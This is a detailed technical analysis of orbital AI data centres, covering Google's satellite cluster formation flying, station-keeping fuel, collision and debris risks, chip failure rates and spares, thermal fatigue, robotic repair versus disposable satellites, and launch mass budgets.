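Here x is the height above the reference satellite, y the distance ahead of it and z the distance to one side of its orbital plane. One dot means a rate of change and two dots an acceleration. The constant n is the angle the reference satellite covers each second, about 0.00107 radians at 650 km. The 3n²x term arises because gravity weakens with height while the centrifugal effect grows. The terms with 2n are the Coriolis effect, the deflection of moving objects seen from a rotating viewpoint.

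Integrating the second equation over time gives ẏ = −2nx + c, where c depends on the satellite's starting position and speed. If the satellite starts with ẏ = −2nx, then c is zero. *Dual-Actuation Emulation of Scaled Relative Orbital Dynamics on a Free-Flyer* (2026) calls this the drift-free condition, and it amounts to giving both orbits the same period. The first equation then becomes:

ẍ = 3n²x − 4n²x = −n²x

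The same equation describes a weight on a spring, so the height oscillates as x = A cos(nt). Substituting this into ẏ = −2nx and integrating gives y = −2A sin(nt), plus a constant if the loop's centre is ahead of or behind the reference satellite. The satellite therefore traces an ellipse twice as long as it is high, whatever the size of A.

If c is not zero, the centre of the ellipse drifts. Carroll shows that it moves by 3π times its height error each orbit. A satellite that averages 1 m too high falls behind by 9.4 m per orbit, enough to close a 100 m gap in about 17 hours. An error of 1 mm per second in forward speed shifts the satellite by almost 18 m per orbit.

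The satellites in Google's cluster follow such ellipses, one inside another. The outermost satellites swing 500 m up and down and 1 km ahead and behind. At any moment the satellites form a grid, with 100 m between them vertically and 200 m along the orbit. A neighbour is closest when it is directly above or below and farthest when it is directly ahead or behind, so each gap widens and narrows twice per orbit. The software company a.i. solutions reproduced this "breathing" in its own flight simulator.

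### What disturbs the pattern

According to SpaceWar, the satellites must continually counteract air drag and irregularities in the Earth's gravity. Around a perfectly round, airless Earth with no other disturbances, the cluster would return to the same arrangement after every orbit without thrust.

The largest disturbance is probably the equatorial bulge that Google relies on to turn the orbit once a year. Its pull differs slightly across the cluster, which gradually distorts the pattern. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that changing the ratio of the ellipses' axes from 2:1 to 2:1.0037 cancels most of this drift and raises the outermost satellites' highest point by less than 2 m. Correcting the remaining drift would take less than 3 m/s of delta-v (the total change in speed the thrusters provide) a year for each kilometre of a satellite's greatest distance from the centre.

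For an outermost satellite, this comes to 15 m/s in five years. For such small changes, the fuel needed is roughly the satellite's mass times the delta-v, divided by the speed of the exhaust. A 600 kg satellite with hydrazine thrusters, whose exhaust leaves at about 2.2 km per second, would need:

600 × 15 ÷ 2,200 ≈ 4.1 kg

An ion thruster with an exhaust speed of 15 km per second would need only 0.6 kg. Satellites nearer the centre would need less.

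Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call this calculation simplistic. It accounts only for the bulge and leaves out air drag, the pressure of sunlight, errors in navigation and thrust, and manoeuvres to avoid debris.

Drag changes the spacing between satellites only when it slows them by different amounts. Suppose the thin air slows one satellite by a ten-millionth of a metre per second every second, a plausible rate at 650 km, and slows its neighbour 10% more because the neighbour is tilted at a slightly different angle. The neighbour sinks slightly and, because lower orbits are faster, moves ahead. It gains half a metre in the first orbit and about 110 m in the first day. Cancelling the difference for a whole year would take a total velocity change of only 0.3 m/s, but the operator has to start within hours.

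The same effect can save fuel, because a satellite can turn its panels to increase its drag. Hunter and D'Amico (2026), in *Closed-form Optimal Propulsive-Differential Drag Control for Large Reconfigurations of Spacecraft Swarms*, developed a way to plan manoeuvres that combine drag with thrusters.

Sunlight pushes on 100 m² of solar panel with a force of about half a millinewton. For most of the year, it arrives nearly at right angles to the orbital plane and shifts a 600 kg satellite's path sideways by less than a metre. Around one solstice, about half the force acts within the plane. A 10% difference in force between two satellites could then change the size of their relative ellipse by 5 m a day. In a simulation in *Photons x Force* (2026), two 100 kg satellites with adjustable louvres start 200 m apart and dock using sunlight alone.

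These additions appear manageable, based on an independent estimate. *PaddleSat Optical Charging Station in Space* (2025), a design for a satellite that would beam power to another 100 to 500 m away, allows 1 to 10 m/s a year for drag, the bulge, navigation errors and collision-avoidance margins. At 10 m/s a year, a 600 kg satellite would use about 14 kg of hydrazine in five years, or 2 kg of propellant with the ion thruster. This supports Beals's statement that the cluster needs only "modest station-keeping maneuvers", at least for a flat cluster in which nothing breaks.

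### Measuring, predicting and correcting

The satellites can measure their relative positions with GPS. Errors from the atmosphere and the GPS satellites' clocks are almost the same for two receivers a few hundred metres apart, so subtracting one measurement from the other removes most of the error. The receivers can also track the radio wave itself, which has a wavelength of 19 cm, and detect movements much smaller than that. Google's laser links could measure the distances between neighbours even more precisely.

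Formation flying requires precise estimates of speed as well as position, because an error of 0.1 mm/s in the estimated speed grows into a position error of almost 2 m after one orbit. D'Amico (*Autonomous Formation Flying in Low Earth Orbit*, 2010) therefore combined GPS measurements with a model of the forces on each satellite and of its thruster firings. The software continually compares the predicted motion with the measurements and adjusts its estimate. D'Amico tested it on a representative flight computer with real receivers and simulated GPS signals.

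The thrusters have to make small, accurate corrections. Velocity changes totalling 3 m/s over a year average about 8 mm/s a day. If a thruster overshoots a day's correction by 1%, the satellite drifts about another 20 m before the next day's correction.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest training a controller much like a neural network. A program simulates the motion of all 81 satellites and adds a penalty whenever they stray from a good arrangement. It then works backwards through the simulation to calculate how each adjustable number in the controller affected the penalty, changes the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats. JAX, Google's software for machine learning, can do these calculations automatically.

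Such a controller could plan for the whole cluster at once, which is useful because a correction by one satellite changes its distance from several others. But its performance is limited by how accurately the simulation models the forces on the satellites. Any predictable force missing from the model appears in orbit as unexpected drift, which takes fuel to correct. Google would also need to show that the controller behaves safely in situations not covered in training. A simpler program on each satellite could block any manoeuvre that would bring two satellites too close.

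Operators have already flown small numbers of spacecraft at similar distances:

| Mission | Satellites | Distance apart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA, from 2010 | 2 | Kilometres down to tens of metres | Tested automatic formation control in low Earth orbit |
| TanDEM-X, from 2010 | 2 | A few hundred metres, at times under 200 m | Mapped the Earth by radar for years |
| CanX-4 and CanX-5, 2014 | 2 | 1 km down to 50 m | Held position to within about a metre |
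| Magnetospheric Multiscale, 2016 | 4 | About 7 km | Flew in a pyramid on a long elliptical orbit |
| Proba-3, 2025 | 2 | 150 m | Reached millimetre accuracy for several hours per orbit, far from the Earth |

TanDEM-X is the closest precedent for Google's plan because its satellites have flown near each other in low orbit for years. These missions leave little doubt that two satellites can fly 150 m apart. A group of 81 satellites has 3,240 pairs that must not collide, and no mission has tested how errors and corrections spread through such a group. Google's pair due in 2027 could test navigation and thruster accuracy, but not how errors and corrections spread among 81 satellites.

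### A dead satellite inside the cluster

A satellite that loses power can no longer correct its position. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) sets a target of a 1 to 3% chance of complete loss per year for 100 kW satellites. If Google's satellites met this target, a cluster of 81 would still lose four to eleven in five years, so the design has to treat dead satellites as routine.

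A dead satellite would probably start to tumble. Its solar panels, normally edge-on to the thin air, would then create much more drag. If its drag rose to five times the healthy value in the earlier example, it would move 100 m ahead in under four hours. Starting from the centre, it would leave the front of the cluster in about 11 hours. The danger of a collision is in the first day, when it passes the satellites ahead of it. By the time it caught up with the cluster from behind, months later, it would be too low to hit the other satellites.

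D'Amico describes an arrangement that reduces this risk. Operators first developed it for satellites in much higher orbits. Small errors in speed accumulate mainly along the direction of flight, so a satellite's position is hardest to predict in that direction. The satellites should therefore stay apart vertically, sideways or both, so that one drifting forwards passes the others instead of hitting them. *Autonomous Guidance Navigation and Control of the VISORS Formation-Flying Mission* (2023) applies the same rule to two spacecraft, which must keep a safe distance even after a sudden loss of control. If that margin shrinks too far, they separate with an escape manoeuvre.

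Google's flat example lacks this protection. Seen from the front, all 81 satellites lie on one vertical line, and each pair is at the same height twice per orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that a sideways swing could make the cluster safer. One way is to tilt the cluster, so that satellites ahead of the centre also fly to one side and those behind fly to the other. From the front, the satellites then form a grid. If each satellite swings as far sideways as it does up and down, every pair stays at least 100 m apart in that view. The tumbling satellite would sink at most about 40 m while crossing the cluster, so it would miss the others even if none of them manoeuvred. *Passively-Safe and Robust Multi-Agent Optimal Control with Application to Distributed Space Systems* (2022) gives similar rules for swarms on more elliptical orbits.

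The tilt increases the fuel needed to maintain the cluster. Some satellites need orbits with a slightly different inclination, the angle between the orbit and the equator, and the Earth's bulge turns those orbits at a different rate, which makes the satellites drift. *Scalable Satellite Swarm Deployment via Distance-based Orbital Transition Under J₂ Perturbation* (2025) removes this drift by giving all satellites the same inclination, but that isn't possible in a tilted grid. By the standard formula for the bulge's effect, holding a 500 m sideways swing requires velocity changes of up to 24 m/s a year, eight times Google's estimate for the flat cluster, plus a smaller amount to keep the tilt aligned. Over five years, the sideways correction would use about 5 kg of ion-thruster fuel, or 32 kg of hydrazine. Halving the tilt would save half of this fuel but also halve the guaranteed distance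 between neighbours.

A thruster that stuck on would be more urgent. A force of 50 millinewtons, typical of a small ion thruster, would move a 600 kg satellite about 100 m in less than half an hour. The neighbouring satellites would have to detect this and react without waiting for instructions from the ground. Two satellites that collided would usually do so at well under 1 m per second. That could break a solar panel or a radiator, but it would not shatter both spacecraft as a collision with debris could.

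### Debris strikes and avoidance manoeuvres

According to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), low Earth orbit contains more than a million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 cm across, and sun-synchronous satellites can collide with them at about 10 km per second. At that speed, a 20-gram fragment carries a million joules, about as much energy as 240 grams of TNT. Most pieces of this size are too small to track from the ground, so the cluster could not dodge them.

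A fragment that hits a solar panel may only punch a hole, but one that hits the body could break the satellite into thousands of pieces and endanger its close neighbours. If the central satellite broke up and its pieces scattered evenly in all directions, about one piece in 700 would hit another member of the cluster on its way out, assuming each satellite presents a target of 26 m². A break-up into several thousand pieces could therefore damage several satellites within minutes. Doubling the spacing between satellites would cut the expected number of hits to a quarter.

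The operator can avoid larger objects, but a cluster has less room to move than a single satellite. In 2019, the European Space Agency raised its Aeolus satellite by about 350 m to avoid a Starlink satellite, according to the journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan. If one member of Google's cluster raised its average height that much, it would fall more than 3 km behind the others in a single orbit, possibly passing close to some of them.

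Moving all 81 satellites together makes more sense. Raising the orbit by 350 m takes about 0.19 m/s, and returning takes the same. If one satellite thrust 1% more than its neighbour, the two would shift by 33 m relative to each other every orbit, so the cluster would need to correct its spacing almost immediately. A day's warning makes this much easier, because a change of 1 cm/s moves the cluster 2.6 km along its orbit in that time, and the same 1% error shifts neighbours by less than 2 m per orbit.

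Such manoeuvres may be frequent. Simanaitis Says (2026), a personal blog, quotes the writer Hannah Richter as saying that SpaceX satellites together make one every 75 seconds on average. For a fleet of about 9,000, that is roughly one a week per satellite. A cluster would not need 81 times as many, because an object that threatens one member usually threatens the whole group. But raising and lowering the cluster's orbit by 350 m every week would require 20 m/s of delta-v per satellite each year. Turyshev treats collision avoidance as a separate operating state for an orbital data centre. A training job might have to pause whenever a manoeuvre disrupted the laser links.

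*Averting 'Gravity'* (2026) cites research on Starlink data showing that one avoidance manoeuvre can trigger others in a large constellation. It also points out that many long-term simulations assume every manoeuvre succeeds. Both problems are likely to be worse in a cluster, where the nearest satellite is 100 m away.

A distant collision could add to the threats. *Space Sustainability* (2026) reports that debris from one accidental collision at 790 km spread between 200 and 1,700 km. Richter, as quoted on the blog, writes that six of 16 planned constellations passed the threshold for runaway growth in debris. According to *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025), satellites should be able to keep operating after a major collision, though with a higher risk of damage. For Google, this would mean more frequent manoeuvres and more dead satellites rather than a sudden end to the cluster.

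### Shade, heat and tighter packing

Satellites in a flat cluster hardly shade each other, because sunlight arrives from the side. Pénot and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters*, modelled each satellite as a disc facing the Sun. In Google's layout, shading began only at a disc radius of 50 m, at which neighbours would touch. The type of Starlink satellite they consider reaches about 15 m from its centre.

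Neighbouring satellites blocking a radiator's view is also a minor problem at this spacing. A 100 m² neighbour at 100 m fills about 0.3% of a radiator's effective view, and all the satellites on one side of the radiator together fill about 1% at most. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues raise the issue mainly for much denser clusters, which would need continuous forces, such as those from magnets, to hold their shape.

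Pénot and Balakrishnan found that Google could fit 367 satellites into the same 1 km radius and still keep them 100 m apart. Their cluster is a flat disc tilted by 60° to the orbital plane. At that angle, each satellite circles the centre, so the disc turns like a wheel and the distances between satellites never change. More satellites fit because they can use the full circle instead of an ellipse half as high, and because a hexagonal grid packs them more tightly than a square one.

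Copying the network of a data centre on Earth would require some satellites to mainly route traffic, so not all of the 367 could carry many chips. If each routing satellite could handle 12 laser links, only about 200 satellites would be left for computing, according to a formula derived by Pénot and Balakrishnan.

The simulation also assumes undisturbed orbits. The formula for the effect of Earth's equatorial bulge implies that the outermost satellites would need velocity corrections of up to about 40 m/s a year to maintain their sideways motion. Seen from the front, the disc looks like a line, so it lacks the protection that D'Amico recommends against a drifting satellite.

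Shading would be worse too. Pénot and Balakrishnan assume the Sun is always 8° from the perpendicular to the orbit, and calculate that shading starts at a satellite radius of 19 m. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, that angle grows to about 31° once a year. Sunlight would then arrive edge-on to their disc at some point in every orbit, and even 15 m satellites would shade each other. In Google's flat layout, the same seasonal change would lower the limit only from 50 m to about 43 m.

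## Running hardware that no one can repair

Even a satellite that keeps its place in the cluster for five years will lose computing power as its parts fail. In a data centre on Earth, technicians replace failed chips, memory, power supplies and optical transceivers, and every few years they install a newer generation of chips in the same building. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that replacing a failed TPU by hand is relatively simple and cheap on Earth but "obviously impracticable in space". Their "simplest solution" is to launch more chips than the work requires.

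### How often chips fail

Forethought assumes that 9% of an orbital data centre's chips fail each year, a rate it derives from Meta's 2024 paper on training the Llama 3 models. In Engadget, Andrew McCalip derives the same figure from the same paper, so the two estimates are not independent.

Meta trained on 16,384 Nvidia H100s and listed the causes of every unexpected interruption over 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions, and faults in their high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. Scaling these up to a year gives the familiar figure:

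(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.09

This figure counts interruptions, and some of the GPUs may have worked again after a reset, so the rate of permanent loss could be lower, perhaps 5%. But the count leaves out failures of hosts, cables and power supplies, which can also put a chip out of use, and none of Meta's hardware had been through a rocket launch. One reader of Forethought's analysis thought it generous to assume that chips would fail no faster in orbit. McCalip calls the failure rate one of the biggest uncertainties in the economics of orbital data centres.

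### Burn-in, vibration and heat

Hardware tends to fail most often when it is new or worn out. Some parts leave the factory with defects that stop them within weeks. The rest fail at a low, fairly steady rate for years, until wear raises the rate.

Engineers remove many of the defective parts through burn-in, which means running new hardware under heavy load before delivering it. If 2% of new TPUs were defective and those chips lasted five weeks on average, ten weeks of burn-in would catch about 86% of the defective ones. Google could probably do this cheaply by using the chips in its own data centres first.

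Burn-in can't catch damage from the launch. Vibration can partly crack a solder joint or loosen a connector without stopping the chip, and Turyshev warns that the fault may appear only when the operator starts up the satellite. A technician on the ground could push a loose connector back in within a minute, but in orbit the same fault could disable a whole board.

Manufacturers test spacecraft before launch by shaking them on vibration tables, exposing them to loud noise and sudden shocks, and running them in a vacuum. A Forethought researcher said in a reply to readers that SpaceX seems to save money by testing Starlink satellites less thoroughly and accepting more failures, because each satellite is relatively cheap. A satellite full of AI chips would justify more testing.

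Repeated heating does slower damage. A chip's package and the circuit board beneath it expand by different amounts as they warm, which deforms the solder between them. After enough cycles, a crack crosses the joint. Turyshev uses the Coffin–Manson relation to describe this:

Δε/2 = ε′(2N)ᶜ

Δε is the range of permanent strain in each cycle, N is the number of cycles the joint survives, and ε′ and c are constants of the material. With c around −0.5, a typical value for solder, halving the strain quadruples the joint's life.

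Suppose a joint survives 5,000 temperature swings of 60°C and therefore about 20,000 swings of 30°C. If a satellite idled its chips once per orbit, they would go through about 27,000 swings in five years. With swings of 30°C, the joints would fail in less than four years.

In Google's orbit, the chips could run continuously for most of the year. But for about three months around one solstice, the satellites would pass through the Earth's shadow on every orbit, for up to 19 minutes. If the chips cooled by 30°C each time, the roughly 6,600 temperature swings over five years would use up a third of the joints' life. Another 200 complete shutdowns, with swings of 60°C, would use up 4% more. The joints would probably last, and batteries that kept the chips running in the shadow would reduce the wear.

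Google's prototype could quickly test how TPUs withstand repeated temperature swings because it runs the chips in short bursts. If it ran the same TPU on every orbit for a year, that chip would go through about 5,400 swings, most of what a continuously running satellite would experience in five years.

### How many spares a satellite needs

If 5% of the chips fail each year, 0.95⁵, or 77%, still work after five years. At 9%, 62% do. The number of spares needed to finish with full capacity depends on whether the spares age while they wait:

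| Chips failing each year | Working after five years | Average over five years | Spares per 100 chips, if they fail as fast as the others | Spares per 100 chips, if unused ones never fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 88% | 29 | 26 |
| 9% | 62% | 80% | 60 | 47 |

A spare that stays switched off avoids most of the heat that ages a chip, but it still absorbs radiation and goes through the launch. The true number probably lies between the values in the last two columns.

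If 9% of chips fail each year, and spares fail at the same rate as chips in use, a satellite would have to start with about 103 chips to have an average of 64 working after five years. To be 95% sure of having at least 64, it would have to start with about 116. A cluster needs fewer spares if its satellites can take over each other's work, because those with fewer failures than average can make up for those with more.

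Forethought estimates that an operator would need about 38% more solar panels, racks and cooling over five years, matching the share of chips that would have failed by then. It assumes that each failed chip leaves its share of the power and cooling unused, and that the operator makes up the loss by launching complete new satellites.

Spare chips on board would avoid much of that waste. When a chip failed, a spare would use its electricity and its share of the radiator. The satellite would have to carry the extra chips, their circuit boards and their connections to the cooling system, but not 38% more of everything else. The solar panels may also fade with age. According to a reader's breakdown, Forethought's model has them losing 8% of their output each year. After five years they would produce 66% of their original power, enough to run only slightly more than the 62% of chips that still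 worked.

The spares themselves are expensive. At the 9% rate, technicians on Earth would also install about 47 new chips per 100 over five years, but they could buy each one as needed. Google would have to pay for all the spares before launch, and by the fifth year it would be switching on chips of an old design.

### When a shared part fails

Spare chips don't help if the satellite loses something that all of them need. Suppose a satellite has one coolant pump, one power distribution unit and one flight computer, and needs all three to work. Turyshev assumes that such parts fail at rates of 4%, 3.5% and 2.5% a year. At those rates, the satellite has a 39% chance of failing within five years, even if every TPU still works.

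With two of each part, either of which could do the job alone, the chance would fall to about 7%. This assumes that the two copies fail independently, but a software error or a manufacturing defect could disable both.

Host failures cause smaller losses than TPU failures. If 9% of TPUs fail each year, 62% are still usable after five years. If each host serves four TPUs and 3% of hosts also fail each year, that share falls to 54%. Google could reduce this additional loss by letting a second host take over a failed host's TPUs.

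Starlink gives some reason for optimism, because SpaceX has built its satellites cheaply and in large numbers without losing many of them. The Forethought researcher, citing a public catalogue of satellites, put failures of the second-generation Starlinks at about 1.1% some three years into their planned five-year life. But the researcher noted that orbital data centres would have more moving parts, and listed failed cooling units and broken flywheels among the faults that could disable a whole satellite.

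Google will need a large fleet to measure such a low loss rate. Turyshev calculates that showing a rate below 1% a year with 95% confidence takes about 300 satellite-years without a loss. A cluster of 81 satellites would need almost four years to accumulate that much operating time.

### Running with fewer chips

An operator could also accept the losses and let each satellite's output decline. If output fell 9% a year, a satellite would average 80% of its initial capacity over five years, so a fleet that started 25% larger would do the same total work as one with no losses. This approach is reasonable for inference because the operator can send fewer requests to a satellite that has lost chips.

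Training is more vulnerable to chip failures, since a single one can disrupt the whole system, as Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won’t Be In Space Anytime Soon* points out. At a failure rate of 9% a year, a 10,000-chip job would permanently lose a chip about every ten hours. These failures would be much rarer than the radiation faults Google measured, and the same checkpoints would limit the lost work. But after each one, the software would also have to bring in a spare or divide the job among fewer chips.

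Without technicians, the operator has to find faults from sensor readings alone. Turyshev expects about 100,000 sensor channels and counters for each megawatt of computing. Checking each one once a second would mean 8.6 billion checks a day. To keep false alarms to one every ten days, only one check in 86 billion could raise a false alarm. A threshold that strict would miss many slow faults, so the software has to combine readings from different sensors and track how they change.

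### A design for robotic repair

Turyshev's August 2026 study examines what it would take to maintain a 1 MW data centre in orbit, assuming there is a good reason to build one. In its design, ten satellites each deliver 100 kW to their chips, and an eleventh is a spare. The chips sit in 200 replaceable cartridges, each of which uses 5 kW and weighs 20 to 35 kg.

Turyshev assigns a failure rate to each type of part:

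| Part | Number | Failures per part per year | Replacements per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cartridge | 200 | 12% | 24 |
| Storage module | 700 | 3% | 21 |
| Transceiver | 400 | 2.5% | 10 |
| Network switch | 40 | 8% | 3 |
| Pump | 40 | 4% | 2 |
| Robot or set of robot joints | 12 | 10% | 1 |
| Other parts | – | – | 9 |

Each year, robots would make 70 repairs and 323 to 349 planned replacements, mainly to install newer hardware before the old fails. For example, they would replace each cartridge every four years and each storage module every five. These roughly 400 jobs a year would take 560 to 700 robot-hours. The cluster would need 5.3 to 9.0 tonnes of deliveries a year, and Turyshev's nominal figure is 6.6 tonnes.

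The rates are design assumptions rather than measurements, and the one for cartridges looks low compared with Meta's. If each cartridge held five 1 kW chips and 9% of the chips failed each year, the cluster would lose about 90 chips a year, but Turyshev allows for only 24 failed cartridges. The operator could leave a cartridge in place after its first chip failed, but the satellite would then lose some capacity. Turyshev says the cartridge failure rate is uncertain by a factor of two to four.

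Replacing a cartridge should take 1 to 1.5 hours. Software first moves the cartridge's work elsewhere. The machine then cuts the power and coolant, discharges any stored electricity, and grips the cartridge before unlatching it. After inserting the new one, it tests the connections and runs a trial job.

The order matters because a cartridge running at full power without coolant warms by 0.4°C a second, which would use up a 25°C safety margin in about a minute. A power circuit could also still hold 800 joules after the machine disconnects it, enough to damage a connector or the robot's gripper.

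The workload would take less than a fifth of one robot's time, but Turyshev calls for three or four robots because they also break down. If the robots completed 99% of their jobs without outside help, a 1 MW cluster would have four stuck jobs a year, and a 1 GW system would have 4,000. Turyshev wants no more than one stuck job in a thousand, and proving that with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

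Robots have already done some of this work. Operators on the ground have used Dextre, a robot on the International Space Station, to replace batteries and cameras. Commercial vehicles have docked with ageing communications satellites to extend their lives. Samantha Kenyon's remark that only astronauts can service a satellite today is therefore slightly too strong. But these missions involved few operations, and none replaced hundreds of modules a year. The consultancy BCG rates maintenance in orbit and cooling as primary bottlenecks for space-based data centres over the next five to ten years.

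Human technicians would be useful mainly for damage that robots can't handle. *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) puts the cost of keeping four to six technicians in orbit at $500 million to $1.5 billion a year. Turyshev finds that a permanent crew might make sense only for data centers of several hundred megawatts or more.

### Repair or "fly till you die"

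McCalip told Engadget that "there's no case in which repair makes sense" and that the satellites should "fly till you die". Turyshev accepts discarding whole satellites in early demonstrations, but not as routine practice beyond a few megawatts.

Turyshev's main argument for replacing only the cartridges is that it reduces launch mass. Replacing all ten satellites every four years, at about 5 tonnes each, would require launching 12.5 tonnes a year, compared with 1.25 tonnes a year for the cartridges alone. Tomaswick similarly argues that discarding a satellite because its chips are old also discards tonnes of solar panels and radiators that still work.

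The tenfold difference shrinks once the comparison includes everything launched for each approach. Turyshev's nominal cluster weighs 61 tonnes with its robots, stored parts and reserve satellite. With 6.6 tonnes of deliveries a year, the total over 12 years is about 140 tonnes. Three generations of disposable satellites would weigh 150 tonnes. Spare cartridges on board would add about 7 tonnes, and replacing satellites that failed completely would add another 9, for a total of 166 tonnes.

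Repair would therefore save about a sixth of the mass. If the operator replaced the cartridges or the disposable satellites every five years instead of four, both totals would be about 137 tonnes. Turyshev puts the uncertainty in the annual deliveries at 30 to 60%, so launch mass alone isn't enough to decide between repairable and disposable satellites.

This rough comparison leaves out the cost of building the hardware and the extra pumps and other duplicates that disposable satellites would need. With repair, the operator doesn't have to buy new panels and radiators for every generation of chips. Disposable satellites don't require developing repair robots, and each new generation can use a better design throughout. They also need fewer connectors, which can fail.

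Turyshev acknowledges that the study's masses are planning figures and don't come from a complete spacecraft design. They leave out some of the structure, shielding and propulsion that a real system would need. The study also assumes that the operator detects faults before they spread and that regulators allow frequent flights between satellites.

Google's layout makes repair harder. A robot that travelled between satellites would have to fly safely through the tight, constantly moving cluster. A fixed robot on every satellite would avoid this, but small satellites would need more robots for the same amount of computing. McCalip's disposable satellites therefore look better for Google's first clusters, although "no case" for repair is too strong. A mature repair system that needed 4 tonnes of deliveries a year, the middle of the 3 to 5 tonnes Turyshev hopes for, would require launching about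 a fifth less mass over 12 years than replacing disposable satellites every five years.

Keeping spare satellites in orbit is useful even if the satellites are disposable. Turyshev assumes that a replacement takes 180 days to arrive from Earth, while a spare already nearby could take over within a day. Spares would be especially useful for training, since losing a satellite also breaks laser links that its neighbours use.

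### Is an old chip still worth running?

Tomaswick reports that AI chips become obsolete every three to five years. A satellite's chips could therefore work perfectly and still be a poor use of its solar panels.

Turyshev treats obsolescence like an additional failure rate. If chips fail at a rate λ and the work that new chips do per watt grows at a rate g, a satellite's average output over T years, compared with a system of the same power that always has the newest chips, is:

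(1 − e^(−(λ + g)T)) ÷ ((λ + g)T)

Suppose performance per watt doubles every two years (g = 0.35) and 9% of the chips fail each year (λ = 0.094). Over five years, the satellite would average 40% of the computing output of a new satellite with the same power supply. By the end of the fifth year, it would deliver 11%.

Most of this shortfall would also affect a data centre on Earth that kept its original type of chip. If technicians replaced every failed chip with an identical one, it would average 48%. But they could raise the average to 67% by installing a new generation halfway through. As one reader of Forethought's analysis argued, only ground systems can take advantage of more efficient chips.

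Supporters of orbital computing can reply that the satellite's electricity is already paid for. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that US data centres spend $570 to $3,000 a year on power for each kilowatt of computing. An operator on Earth will eventually switch off an old chip because it earns less than its electricity costs, or because a newer chip could earn more in its place. In orbit, there is no electricity bill and no one can install a newer chip, so the old one is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs to control the satellite and send data to and from it.

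That justifies keeping an old satellite running, but not launching one. The operator buys the panels, radiators and chips at the start and has to recover their cost from work that loses value each year. Extra years of service improve the return, though less than the first years do. To last that long, the satellite also needs memory that can withstand the additional radiation and enough fuel to hold its position.

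Older satellites would be more useful for inference than for training the largest models, because they could still run smaller models and many requests don't need the newest one. If Google replaced failed satellites one at a time, a cluster would gradually end up with chips of different speeds. In synchronised training, the fast chips would have to wait for the slow ones unless the software gave the slow ones less work. Google may therefore find it easier to build each training cluster from one generation of chips and use the whole cluster for inference as it ages.

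## What the solutions weigh and cost to launch

Most remedies for heat, radiation and failing hardware add mass, which raises the cost of launch. Keeping the chips cooler requires a larger radiator, reducing their radiation dose requires more metal around them, and the satellite has to carry spares because no one can repair it. Even if engineers solve all three problems, the satellite could be too expensive to launch.

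Specific mass is the spacecraft's mass in kilograms per kilowatt of power. Turyshev puts it at 34 to 59 kg for each kilowatt delivered to the chips. Tomaswick (2026) reported this range in November in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* and gave about 5 tonnes for a single 100 kW satellite. If launch costs $200 per kilogram and the satellite works for five years, each extra kilogram per kilowatt adds $40 per kilowatt to the yearly cost. At the published price of a Falcon 9, it adds about $670.

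### One satellite, part by part

Turyshev calculates the mass of the panels and radiators from the power they handle and gives a range for each of the other parts. In an example cluster, Turyshev allows 1.5 tonnes per satellite for these other parts, plus a share of the gateway satellites that exchange data with the ground. The last column shows one plausible way to divide the 1.5 tonnes.

| Part | Turyshev's figure for 100 kW delivered to the chips | Example |
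|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 1,690 kg | 1,690 kg |
| Radiators | 1,250 kg | 1,250 kg |
| Computers and cold plates | 300–2,000 kg | 600 kg |
| Structure and unfolding mechanisms | 200–700 kg | 320 kg |
| Shielding | 20–400 kg | 160 kg |
| Thrusters and fuel | 80–500 kg | 150 kg |
| Pointing and navigation | 30–120 kg | 50 kg |
| Control electronics and wiring | 20–80 kg | 40 kg |
| Communications | 5–80 kg | 40 kg |
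| Margin for growth | 10–25% of the parts from computers to communications | 140 kg |
| Share of gateway satellites | 500 kg | 500 kg |
| Total | | 4,940 kg |

Solar panels and radiators make up 60% of the satellite's mass, and the computers only 12%. The solar panels are the heaviest item, and their mass depends strongly on the design. Turyshev assumes they produce 100 watts per kilogram, within a surveyed range of 30 to 165. They would weigh 1 tonne at the top of that range and 5.6 tonnes at the bottom, which is more than the whole satellite in the table.

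Disposing of the satellite would use most of its fuel. If holding position takes 10 m/s of velocity change a year, an ion thruster would use about 17 kg of fuel for this in five years. Lowering the orbit from 650 km to about 200 km, where air drag soon brings the satellite down, would use another 85 kg. Hydrazine thrusters would need about 500 kg for both jobs.

Turyshev's example includes no battery because its satellite never enters the Earth's shadow. Running Google's chips through the seasonal shadow periods, which last up to 19 minutes, would take 230 to 410 kg of batteries by Turyshev's formula. Pausing the chips instead would lose less than 5% of the year's computing, so adding batteries and pausing cost roughly the same per unit of work.

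The table also leaves out spare chips. At a failure rate of 9% a year, enough spares for five years would add about 300 kg, or 6%. A fleet without spares would have to start 25% larger to do the same work, so spares save launch mass overall, although Google would still have to buy the chips.

Google's use of small satellites adds mass because each one needs its own flight computer, pointing system and laser terminals. For 100 kW satellites, Turyshev's ranges for the parts other than panels, batteries and radiators add up to about 7 to 40 kg per kilowatt delivered to the chips. The headline range includes only 5 to 30 kg for those other parts, so a small satellite could reach 69 kg per kilowatt at the heavy end.

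### The Starlink yardstick

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no mass budget for a TPU satellite. Instead, they use the Starlink v2 mini as a reference. It weighs 575 kg, and they estimate that its panels produce 28 kW, which works out to roughly 20 kg per kilowatt of solar output. That looks far better than Turyshev's 34 to 59 kg.

Much of the gap arises because the Starlink figure is per kilowatt the panels produce when new, while Turyshev's range is per kilowatt delivered to the chips. In Turyshev's example, the whole spacecraft needs 1.25 kW to deliver 1 kW to the chips. Losses in the power electronics raise this to 1.36 kW, and an allowance for interrupted sunlight raises it to 1.44 kW. The panels also fade to 85% of their original output, so they have to produce 1.69 kW when new. Multiplying the Starlink figure by 1.69 gives about 34 kg per kilowatt, the bottom of Turyshev's range.

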